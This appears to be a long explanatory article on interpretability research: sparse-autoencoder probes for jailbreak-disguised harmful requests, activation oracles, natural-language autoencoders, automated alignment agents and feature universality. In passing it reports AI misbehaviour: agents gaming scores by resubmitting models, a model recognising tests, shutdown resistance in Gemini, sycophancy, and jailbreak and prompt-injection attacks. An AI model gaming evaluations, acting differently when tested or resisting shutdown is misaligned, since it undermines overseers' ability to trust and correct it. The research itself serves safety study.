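Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose to detect requests for harmful help. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training examples. A sparse probe uses only one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. If the dictionary's features match the concepts the model uses, a sparse probe should rely on relevant ones, such as violence, and keep working on unfamiliar prompts. The team tested this prediction on Google's Gemma 2 9B.

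They trained the probes on 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts. To make the task harder, they disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, text designed to get past a model's safety training. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. A further 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training prompts.

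The researchers scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt *x⁺* above a random harmless one *x⁻*:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\left(s(x^{+}) > s(x^{-})\right)$$

Here *s* is the probe's score, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single feature couldn't fit its training examples. A sparse probe with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training the sparse autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap.

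The sparse autoencoders also lost useful information. When the team trained an ordinary probe on the reconstructed activations, its score on familiar prompts fell by less than 0.003. On unfamiliar prompts, it fell by 0.048 with the original sparse autoencoders and 0.039 with the retrained ones.

The reason the prediction failed is less clear. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or it may be, but the dictionary lacks some of them. The dictionary may also represent accidental patterns just as well as relevant ones, in which case making a probe sparse would not favor the relevant ones. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of these causes, and are no longer sure that even a perfect sparse autoencoder should have won. The test was therefore more useful for deciding where to direct effort than for explaining how Gemma represents harmful intent.

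The researchers say this one task wouldn't have changed their plans by itself. But other teams had reported disappointing results when using sparse autoencoders to remove knowledge from models, steer them and detect deception. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on a wide variety of datasets. Sparse autoencoder probes beat simpler methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods gave no consistent improvement. A reader of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about this research, objected that the research used the same layer of the model for every task. A concept might correspond to a few clean features at another layer, and using the wrong layer would hurt a sparse probe far more than an ordinary one.

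Other results favor sparse autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues found that they had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology, where the evidence may be spread throughout a prompt. Google DeepMind cites Nguyen and colleagues as a counterexample to its own conclusion, because sparse autoencoders seemed better for building classifiers that detect personal information, though they did worse when the data was entirely in English.

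The harmful-intent experiment also showed that sparse autoencoders can help researchers find flaws in their data. In an early version, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then found that some of the harmless prompts were questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. They doubt they would have noticed this using only ordinary probes, without reading through the data themselves. Correcting the data probably helped the ordinary probe too, so the comparison may have been slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in data by looking at the passages that most strongly activate an ordinary probe.

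The team concluded that sparse autoencoders are useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, but that researchers who already know which concept they are looking for should collect examples of it and use a simpler method. It therefore stopped prioritizing research on improving sparse autoencoders, but still uses them for exploration.

### From "the information is present" to "this component plays this role"

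The ordinary probe's score shows that Gemma's activations contain information about harmful intent. It doesn't show that Gemma uses this information when deciding whether to refuse. Hu and colleagues separate the claims that researchers often run together:

1. The information is present. A probe can read it from the activations.
2. The model uses the information. Removing or changing it alters later computations or behaviour in the expected way.
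3. The component that carries the information plays a particular role. Researchers state what operation it performs, then predict where and when an intervention will have an effect, and what will stay the same.
4. Several components work together in a particular arrangement. Researchers disrupt the connections between them and check the intermediate results.
5. Some part of the explanation is stable. It survives when they change the task, the conditions or the trained network.

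At every step, the result may depend on how researchers measure it. They can also go back and revise an earlier claim.

Hu and colleagues use birdsong to show why the third claim needs more evidence than the second. If scientists suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird immediately has trouble singing. If they permanently destroy the region instead, the bird has trouble at first but then recovers, which suggests that the region isn't essential for song. Sudden silencing also disrupts other circuits that receive signals from the region, so scientists can't tell from the effect what the region itself does.

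Language models can produce the opposite error. After researchers remove an attention head, later parts of the model may partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. Removing an important component may therefore have only a small effect, making the component look unimportant. In both cases, an intervention measures how the whole system responds as well as what the altered part contributes.

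A safety project doesn't always need all five claims. Developers building a monitor that flags harmful requests mainly need the information to be present and the probe to stay reliable, even if the model never uses that information. Someone who wants to change how a model decides to refuse needs to know what information the model uses, and probably what role the relevant components play. The shutdown study concluded which instructions affect Gemini's behaviour without identifying any internal component. This was enough to show that the original experiment was poor evidence of a survival drive, but not enough to predict how Codex would behave.

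### Exploring with a deadline

Google DeepMind also allows projects without a fixed target. It advises researchers to start with something likely to matter for future systems, such as worrying behaviour in a model that people already use. It holds projects on toy models, very small language models and model organisms to a higher standard, because these models' oddities may not appear in advanced models.

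During the roughly two weeks of exploration, researchers stop every few days to ask whether they have found anything. At the end, they look for a test that could show their idea is wrong. If they can't find one, they should either move on or extend the period, only once and with a new deadline. Slower research, such as designing new model architectures, needs more time.

Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin used this approach to study what a model learns when developers train it to reason at length. They compared its predictions with those of the base model it was trained from. The biggest differences came at the start of certain sentences, especially ones where the model began with "Wait" and reconsidered its work. When they gave the base model the word "Wait", it continued fairly well. This suggested that the base model could already backtrack but couldn't identify when to do so.

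To test this, the researchers let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to decide when the base model should backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers chose this test after exploring, to fit their idea, but it could still have failed. They measured success by the quality of the answers. The team prefers this kind of evidence to a claim stated only in interpretability's own terms, such as that a feature with a plausible label has some causal effect.

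The team combined both approaches when it searched training transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro. The transcripts came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful behaviour. Anything the model learnt at this stage should have left some trace in them, but the researchers had no particular use for the data at first. They then adopted two tentative goals, to discover strange behaviour in future models and to find out whether reinforcement learning makes models aware that they are being tested. The corresponding proxy tasks were to look for strange behaviour in Gemini 3 Pro and for signs of test awareness in its transcripts.

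The researchers found some awareness of testing in the transcripts, along with apparent frustration, such as "My trust in reality is fading". This doesn't show that the training caused the awareness. The next step would be to check whether the behaviour earned rewards, and if so, why. The researchers say their work was much less productive before they had a goal in mind, though they give no figures.

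Jack Lindsey relies less on objective tasks. His five-person team at Anthropic picks an interesting question, tries many methods until it understands what is happening, and often finds a measurable task only at the end. Lindsey values such tasks as a final check but finds them of little help during the research. The team's work on steering a model to stop it from recognising tests began when someone wondered what would happen if the model believed it was in real use.

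That project shows why an early target can be misleading. The researchers wanted to accurately measure how often the model misbehaved, so choosing the steering vector that produced the most misbehaviour would have been a mistake. Stopping the model from mentioning tests would also have been a poor target, because many vectors did that without revealing the change in behaviour that made the finding important.

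Google DeepMind considers Lindsey's team unusually successful and gives two reasons why most researchers can't safely copy its approach. The team is likely to come across something interesting because it has access to private training data and is often among the first to look inside a new model. It also has very good judgement about which leads to follow. Google DeepMind's own researchers share the first advantage, since they also have early access to advanced models and their training transcripts. For them, strict deadlines are justified more by how easily people persist with unproductive ideas.

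### Objections to proxy tasks

Researchers can get better at a proxy task without getting closer to the real goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". If the test contains only such cases, the detector will score very well but miss a model that plans its lies carefully.

The team responds by continually looking for ways the proxy and the goal might differ, testing methods on different kinds of data, and replacing a proxy that has stopped being useful. Researchers can also make a task harder in a relevant way. For example, they might let only a weaker model read a model's output, and not read it themselves, to imitate studying an AI too advanced for people to understand. These precautions help most with differences that someone has already thought of.

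Researchers usually make a model organism by giving a finished model extra training on examples of the unwanted behaviour or documents about it. This may make the behaviour unrealistically easy to find, a concern that Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues investigate in *The Model Organism Lottery*. If it does, a method could pass a test on a model organism but fail on a model that developed the same behaviour during ordinary training.

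Some critics worry more that researchers who must outperform prompting on a metric may abandon work that improves their understanding but doesn't score higher. Methods that work inside a model also often take more resources than prompting. Google DeepMind replies that a proxy task can measure understanding directly. For instance, to find the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from deceiving people, a researcher needs a correct idea of why it deceives them.

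The team also applies different standards to methods and explanations. Researchers who propose a method have to compare it with simpler ones, while those who offer an explanation mainly have to confirm a prediction that wasn't obvious. This answers much of the objection, but the team also requires explanations to be relevant to safety and thinks most discoveries about today's models aren't directly useful, so an accurate explanation with no known use would still struggle to get support. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, wants the field to analyse problems that people care about, but also to do more deep theoretical work and depend less on AI safety for its purpose.

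A third difficulty is that researchers can't design a proxy task for a problem nobody has noticed. People had long predicted that models would behave differently when they recognised a test, but Google DeepMind says there was little sign of this before 2025. Its team relies on exploratory projects, sparse autoencoders and models' written reasoning to find such problems. But looking inside a model doesn't guarantee that researchers will notice a problem before it appears in the model's behaviour. Potts gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that began to flatter its users excessively. People noticed the flattery in its responses, and developers fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals gave warning.

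## Does automating interpretability remove the need to choose?

Cataloguing and hypothesis testing compete for researchers' time. If AI systems could describe everything in a model and test every explanation at almost no cost, a laboratory could do both and wouldn't have to choose where to start. AI systems already do three kinds of interpretability work, which differ in what people have to supply and in how anyone can tell whether the result is right:

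| Job | What goes in | What comes out | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling features | Passages of text, with a feature's activation on each token | A short description of what activates the feature | How well a language model can predict the activations from the description alone |
| Finding a circuit | A behaviour, and prompts that produce it | A small set of components and connections | How closely the output matches the original when only those parts work normally |
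| Running an investigation | A goal, a model and some tools | An explanation, or a changed model | Whether the explanation matches a known answer, or how the changed model does on benchmarks |

### Labels and circuits

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard way of automating labels. They showed GPT-4 some passages together with the activations of one neuron in the much older GPT-2 XL, and asked what the neuron responded to. A language model then predicted the neuron's activations from the description alone, and they scored the description by how well the predictions matched the real values. Just over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons got a description that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

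Labelling has since become cheaper. In a 2024 talk, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Jacob Steinhardt described a system that uses only small open models and writes descriptions of neurons "at or slightly above human quality". Human quality is a modest standard, since Ameisen and colleagues found many mistakes in their own labels for addition features. The score also measures only whether a label predicts when a feature is active, so a label can score perfectly even if the feature has no effect on the model's behaviour.

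Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits, also in 2023. Their program, ACDC, starts with every connection between a model's components and works backwards from the output. At each connection *e*, it replaces the activation passing along it with one from a different prompt. It removes the connection permanently if

$$D(M \,\|\, C \setminus e) - D(M \,\|\, C) < \tau$$

Here *D* measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from those of the full model *M*, *C* is the circuit so far, and *τ* is a threshold that the researcher sets. In one test, GPT-2 Small had to complete a range of years with an end year later than the start year. The program kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

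Attribution graphs now do a similar job for a single prompt. Barez and colleagues liken both methods to 1990s work that extracted the rules of small recurrent networks as simple state machines. Labelling can run over a whole dictionary of features without anyone choosing what to study, so it mainly speeds up cataloguing, while circuit search mainly helps people who already have a behaviour to explain.

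### Explanations in plain language

Newer systems describe activations in sentences. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned language models to answer written questions about activations inserted into their prompts. An auditor can then ask whether a model is uncertain about something without first training a probe for uncertainty. In more than half of the roughly one million training examples, the model had to give words that came before or after the point in the text where the activation was taken. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only 10 hours on one GPU.

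A natural-language autoencoder doesn't need a question. One language model, the verbalizer *V*, writes a description *z* of an activation *h*, and another, the reconstructor *R*, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained the pair to minimise the average error:

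$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - R(z)\|^2\right], \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that researchers can't check the descriptions directly because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so they judge the reconstruction instead. The formula doesn't require *z* to be readable, so the team first trained both models on ordinary summaries of text and then penalised the verbalizer for straying far from that style.

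Researchers can find things in these descriptions that they weren't looking for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, the descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the team to faulty training examples, which paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language.

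### How often the explanations are wrong

An activation oracle's answers are fluent even when they are wrong. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, questioned oracles about Qwen 3 32B as it reasoned through problems. About 49% of the answers were vague or generic, such as that the model was uncertain about its calculations. Others were specific but wrong. While the model worked on a puzzle about melting ice cubes, the oracle answered that it was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

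Even a correct answer may not come from the model's internal state. The oracle can reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, or it can work out the answer from its own knowledge. To test for the first possibility, Jakkli and colleagues took neutral phrases from the model's reasoning about complete problems and inserted the same phrases into its reasoning about versions that lacked a necessary fact. The oracle reported missing information in 59% of cases where nothing was missing and 57% of cases where something was, and it gave the same verdict in both contexts for 53 of the 54 phrases.

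They also examined 2,300 points where the model was about to reconsider its work. The oracle gave a correct and specific reason in about 10% of cases. The share fell to about 5% after they excluded reasons that a language model could infer from the preceding text.

The oracles were good at detecting steering. When the researchers steered the model towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected this at strengths too weak to change the text. Training a model organism may affect its activations in a similar way, which could explain why oracles did so well on model organisms in the original study.

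Some of the poor results may come from the scoring. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen-based oracles often answer "No" to everything. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), one oracle was right only half the time, but its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" ranked the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83. Jakkli and colleagues had reported an AUROC of only about 0.6 on their own sycophancy test. The habit of answering "No" explains that result only if they calculated the AUROC from the oracle's final answers instead of its probabilities.

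Bauer and colleagues improved the training, mainly by writing better questions, but say their oracles "still hallucinate frequently". When asked to name a secret word, the oracle was right in 46.6% of cases. The researchers then sampled ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, which raised accuracy to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of the cases.

Agreement helps with random mistakes but not with consistent ones. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes several oracles trained in the same way, except for the model that supplied the activations. Some of those models had extra training centred on a secret word. According to a post about the experiment, an oracle trained on such a model became unable to name that word. A simple classifier could still find the word in the oracle's own activations, and the oracle was usually confident when it failed.

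Natural-language autoencoders make false claims for a different reason. Their training rewards any text that helps the reconstructor, true or not. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, asked an AI judge to compare each claim in a description with the text the model had been reading. They tested the four autoencoders Anthropic had released for open models. Depending on the autoencoder, the text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. For a sentence that gave a performer's real name, one autoencoder produced several invented names.

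Those percentages don't show how often the descriptions are wrong about the model. If a description correctly mentions a word that the model plans to use later, the judge marks that claim as unsupported because the word isn't in the text yet. The descriptions also contained a lot of accurate information. Using them alone, another model identified properties such as topic and sentiment with 79% to 86% accuracy, and picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates more than 96% of the time.

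Lek and colleagues then trained three autoencoders themselves and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. They also identified a limit to what reconstruction can reward. With activations scaled to length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can achieve is

$$2 - 2\|\mu(z)\|$$

where *μ(z)* is the average of all the activations that the description *z* might refer to. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that narrows this to east or west is informative, but the average is still zero, so the description earns no extra reward. The team's alternative rewards a description for helping to recover an activation from a noisy copy. It kept much of the gain in useful information while slowing the growth of unsupported claims.

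A description can identify an activation without being accurate about it. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a monitoring model used the descriptions to choose between a true account of an activation and an alternative. It chose correctly in all 320 comparisons where the alternative was an account of a different activation. When the alternative was a fluent account of the same activation with one or more false claims, the model chose correctly only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

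Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false details usually fit the general theme of the text, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. So they read the descriptions for repeated themes. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) extended the method, partly by using activations from several layers and positions, and this reduced false claims. They also found that training for too long can make the autoencoders worse at some auditing tasks.

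### Steinhardt's end-to-end proposal

Steinhardt (2025), in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, proposes this kind of system as an alternative to both sides of the debate. He thinks pragmatic researchers pay too little attention to how networks combine simple computations into complex ones. Ambitious interpretability takes this structure seriously, but he finds it very indirect and possibly unachievable. His proposal, published in December 2025, has three steps:

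1. Choose a task that an AI system can do well only if it has learnt something important about a network's internals, such as predicting the result of an intervention.
2. Train an AI assistant on a large amount of data for that task.
3. Make what the assistant has learnt available to people, either by restricting how information flows inside it or by rewarding clear explanations.

Steinhardt's example is the Predictive Concept Decoder, which learns to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. An encoder compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder answers questions using only that list. He values sparse features because people can inspect them, whether or not they solve superposition. He also suggests rewarding assistants for making claims that people can test.

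The approach would make some choices between methods less important. A single assistant could build up broad knowledge of a model and then answer narrow questions about safety. Steinhardt expects that a large enough assistant would understand the model completely, but this is a conjecture, and people would still learn only what they asked about or what the assistant reported unprompted. The first step also depends on finding a task with no shortcuts. Jakkli and colleagues' results show that this is hard, because an oracle can often answer a question about a model's reasoning by reconstructing nearby words.

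### Agents that work on alignment failures

An agent running a whole investigation needs a way to tell whether it is making progress. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a training method to reduce it in a small open model. The agents read earlier research and one another's results, and described each method in writing before trying it. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and the search lasted up to 48 hours.

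The researchers scored each method on three to five benchmarks:

$$c_b = \frac{s_b - s_b^0}{1 - s_b^0}, \qquad S = \left(\prod_{b=1}^{n} c_b\right)^{1/n}$$

*s⁰* is the original model's score on benchmark *b* and *s* is the trained model's score, so *c* is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. Because *S* multiplies these shares, a method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. For all ten problems, the agents' top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

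Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150, so luck probably inflated it. Researchers at leading laboratories might have proposed stronger methods. Agents given a human idea as a starting point did no better than agents that chose their own.

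The agents used model internals, but only to change behaviour. About 24% of their 1,601 methods steered activations. The best method for sycophancy steered a copy of the model away from sycophancy, then trained the model to imitate that copy. For jailbreaks, agents edited the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had found. Steering may have helped. In a run where the agents couldn't use steering or several other techniques, their best sycophancy score fell from 26.4% to 18.7%, but the team ran each condition only once. The scores measured only behaviour, so a method could succeed without a correct explanation of why it worked.

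The agents' success also depended on how well the benchmarks represented the problem. In a separate run, agents tried to reduce prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the data it processes. They received scores from only one benchmark. Their best method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. The researchers also caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

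An agent that has to explain a model usually has no benchmark to guide it, because nobody has a known answer to check its explanation against. Model organisms used in auditing games are an exception. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents using natural-language autoencoders were better than other agents at discovering why one such model misbehaved.

### Ten thousand cheap explanations

Suppose an automated system proposes 10,000 explanations and 1% of them are true. A test detects 80% of the true ones but also passes 5% of the false ones. Among the explanations that pass, the share that are true is

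$$\frac{100 \times 0.8}{100 \times 0.8 + 9{,}900 \times 0.05} = \frac{80}{575} \approx 14\%$$

A second, independent test with the same error rates raises the share to about 72%:

| Stage | True explanations | False explanations | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Passed one test | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Passed both tests | 64 | about 25 | 72% |

If the system proposed ten times as many explanations of the same quality, the percentages wouldn't change, but 5,750 would pass the first test and need a second one. If faster work lowered the share of true proposals to 0.1%, fewer than 2% of the explanations that passed the first test would be true. A much stricter first test would also help. For 90% of the passing explanations to be true, the test could let through only about one in 1,100 false explanations. Genome-wide scans use very strict thresholds for the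 same reason.

The 72% figure assumes that passing the first test doesn't make a false explanation more likely to pass the second. This assumption fails when both tests rely on the same flawed tool. For example, a sparse autoencoder might combine two unrelated concepts into one feature. If both tests use that feature, the same error can make a false explanation pass both. Suppose half of the 495 false explanations that passed the first test did so because of a shared flaw, and are therefore certain to pass the second. About 260 false explanations would then pass both tests, and only about 20% of the explanations that passed both would be true.

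Using the same language model to write explanations and to judge them carries a similar risk. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about this kind of error in whole programmes of automated research, which might look convincing but contain systematic mistakes that both people and agents miss. Developers could then wrongly believe they have made a system safe.

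A test is more independent when its evidence comes from a source other than the autoencoder. In the Russian case, the researchers could read the faulty training examples without relying on the autoencoder. Their test of the rhyme about a starving rabbit was less independent. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and changed related words throughout the autoencoder's description, then used the reconstructor to turn the change into a steering vector. The steering succeeded about half the time. The researchers judged success by the model's output, but the intervention still relied on the autoencoder.

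Automation therefore helps both strategies. Cataloguing takes much less work, but each new entry is another claim that someone may need to test. In targeted work, agents can do much of the testing if the problem has good benchmarks, which people have to build first. Researchers will still have to choose which explanations to test carefully as long as testing an explanation well takes more work than generating one. A laboratory that can check only 100 of its 10,000 explanations will probably check those about deception before those about punctuation.

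## Which findings still hold in a new model?

Even an explanation that passes every test explains only the model that researchers tested. A finding can fail in the next model while the method behind it still works, so it helps to consider findings and methods separately.

| What might transfer | Example | Evidence that it has transferred |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about one model | Attention head 6 in layer 4 of Pythia-160M, a small open model, copies names | The same component does the same job in the new model |
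| A recurring pattern | Models work out who received something by ruling out the name that appears twice | The same explanation passes the same interventions in many independently trained models |
| A method | Training a probe on labelled examples | Researchers repeat the procedure on the new model, and the results match answers they know from another source |
| A trained tool | One particular probe or sparse autoencoder | The tool stays accurate on the new model without retraining |

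Trained tools have a problem that patterns and methods don't. A probe is a list of weights *w*, one for each number in the activation *h*, and its score is the product *w·h*. If the new model's activations contain more numbers, nobody can apply the probe at all. Even a model of the same size may arrange the same information differently. Suppose its activations were an exact rotation *R* of the old ones. Then

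$$(Rw) \cdot (Rh) = w \cdot h$$

so a rotated probe would work perfectly, while the original one could give meaningless scores. Researchers would have to find the rotation or train a new probe, and real models probably differ by more than a rotation.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels at which networks can be similar: they can behave alike, reach their answers by the same steps, represent the same information, or have individual components that do the same jobs. For example, two models might both sort a list correctly but use different steps, with one repeatedly picking out the smallest item and the other swapping neighbouring items.

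The strength of the evidence also depends on how many models researchers examine. If a pattern occurs in a share *p* of models, the chance of finding it in all of five randomly chosen ones is *p*⁵, which is above 5% when *p* is above about 55%. A pattern found in all five models could therefore still be absent from almost half of all models. Five models from one developer, trained on the same data, are even weaker evidence about models in general.

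### The same neurons, the same circuits?

The smallest change researchers can make is to train the same kind of model on the same data from a different random seed, which sets the weights' starting values. Gurnee and colleagues chose this test because universality is most likely between such similar models. They ran 100 million tokens of text through each of five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and looked for neurons that were active on the same inputs.

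With tens of thousands of candidates, some pairs of neurons will match fairly well by chance. The researchers therefore compared each neuron *i* with its best match in every other model, and subtracted the best match they could get from random mixtures of neurons:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \left( \max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m} \right)$$

Here *M* is the set of other models, *ρ* is the correlation with a real neuron and *ρ̄* is the correlation with a random mixture. They called a neuron universal if the result was above 0.5, though they admit no threshold is clearly right. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 passed, along with about 4% of neurons in the small version and about 1% in Pythia-160M.

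These few neurons usually had clear meanings. One was active when the previous token contained a comma, another in medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that over 80% of universal neurons stayed universal at later stages. Removing universal neurons made the models' predictions significantly worse. A catalogue of these neurons would therefore be useful but very short. The models may still represent the same concepts despite the low overlap, because superposition would spread a shared concept across different neurons in each model.

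Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits that recur across training and model sizes. They studied Pythia models, which come with 154 checkpoints (copies saved during training), at sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and over 300 billion tokens of training. At each checkpoint, they used an automated method to search for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on a task.

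They examined one task in detail. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should answer "Mary". At the end of its training, Pythia-160M does this in three steps:

1. Some attention heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Other heads use this information to turn later heads' attention away from "John".
3. A final group copies the remaining name, "Mary", while another group makes the repeated name less likely.

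To test whether a model still worked this way, the researchers removed the heads responsible for a step and measured the effect through the next part of the circuit. They divided this by the effect of removing everything that could have influenced that part. The ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads in the final step. It stayed steady once the circuit had formed, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

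The individual heads were much less stable. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which continued sequences such as the days of the week, lost that role near the end of training just as a third head took it on. The model's performance on the tasks hardly changed. A catalogue entry listing head 6 as a name copier would have become false before training ended, while the three-step explanation remained true.

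The explanation had limits too. Pythia-160M didn't use one type of head that the larger models used to detect repeated names. Heads that suppress repeated words helped Pythia reach the correct answer, but earlier research on the same task in GPT-2 found that they worked against it. Tigges and colleagues also chose tasks simple enough for very small models, and tested only one family of models. They think harder tasks, which a model could solve in more ways, may well give different results.

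### Would a second dictionary contain the same features?

Before researchers look for a sparse autoencoder feature in a new model, they can train a second autoencoder on the original model and see whether the feature appears again.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M. Each had about 32,000 features and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random seed differed. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, and counted it as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 on a scale where 1 means identical directions. Only 42% of features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

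Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on the Pythia layer, and about 35% of the features in any one dictionary still appeared in none of the others. Many of these features had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. A good label is therefore little evidence that another dictionary would contain the feature. They conclude that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up a model's activations, but that researchers shouldn't treat it as a complete list of the features the model uses.

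Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined what happens to the features that don't reappear. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the seed. For each feature *i* in one dictionary, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a similar direction *e*:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left[ \max_j \cos\left(e_i, e_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7 \right]$$

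About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

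Unstable features still captured some of the model's structure, however. Imagine that a model stores some information as positions on a flat sheet of paper. One autoencoder might describe those positions with arrows pointing north and east, and another with arrows pointing north-east and south-east. The two dictionaries share no arrows, but they describe the same sheet. Similarly, Gerasimov and colleagues found that in GPT-2, the space spanned by one dictionary's unstable features accounted for another dictionary's unstable features almost as well as for its own.

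They checked whether this could explain the instability by building artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time, but a feature learnt from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. This shows that the explanation could work, but not that every unstable feature in a real model has the same cause.

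Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder and how long it is trained. Autoencoders with the older penalty on the sum of feature strengths had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Longer training improved stability at first, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. When the researchers trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights as a control, few of the features were stable, yet automated labelling could still give them high scores. Training a second autoencoder can therefore reveal instability that labelling scores would miss.

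More recent models show the same gap between usefulness and reproducibility. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on models of up to 8 billion parameters with varying amounts of data, and compared them with autoencoders trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features had a close match in that autoencoder. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Scores on other tests, such as how well labels predicted a feature's activity, often didn't improve with more data.

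They also prove that two dictionaries will converge as the data grows, but only under certain conditions, one of which is that a single set of features is the best solution. The sheet of paper does not meet this condition, because many pairs of arrows describe it equally well, however much data there is.

Hu and colleagues read both the circuit and autoencoder results as signs that an explanation may be stable when stated more abstractly than it first was. For cataloguers, this means recording the three-step method as well as the head, or the shared space as well as the individual feature. The more abstract entry is more likely to last but contains less information. For example, an engineer who knows only that a model represents something about punctuation within a certain space can't tell which direction to change.

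### From small models to successors

The tests of neurons and circuits used models that are now old and small, but some later work covers larger ones. For example, the main direction in the "Assistant" study recurred in three models from different companies. The researchers calculated it separately for each model and did not transfer a trained vector between models, so this is evidence that the pattern recurs and that the method works on several models.

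Other findings transferred only partly. Features for known and unknown names appeared in models from different companies, but steering those features had weaker effects in some models. The instruction that ended Gemini's resistance to shutdown didn't always work on OpenAI's Codex models.

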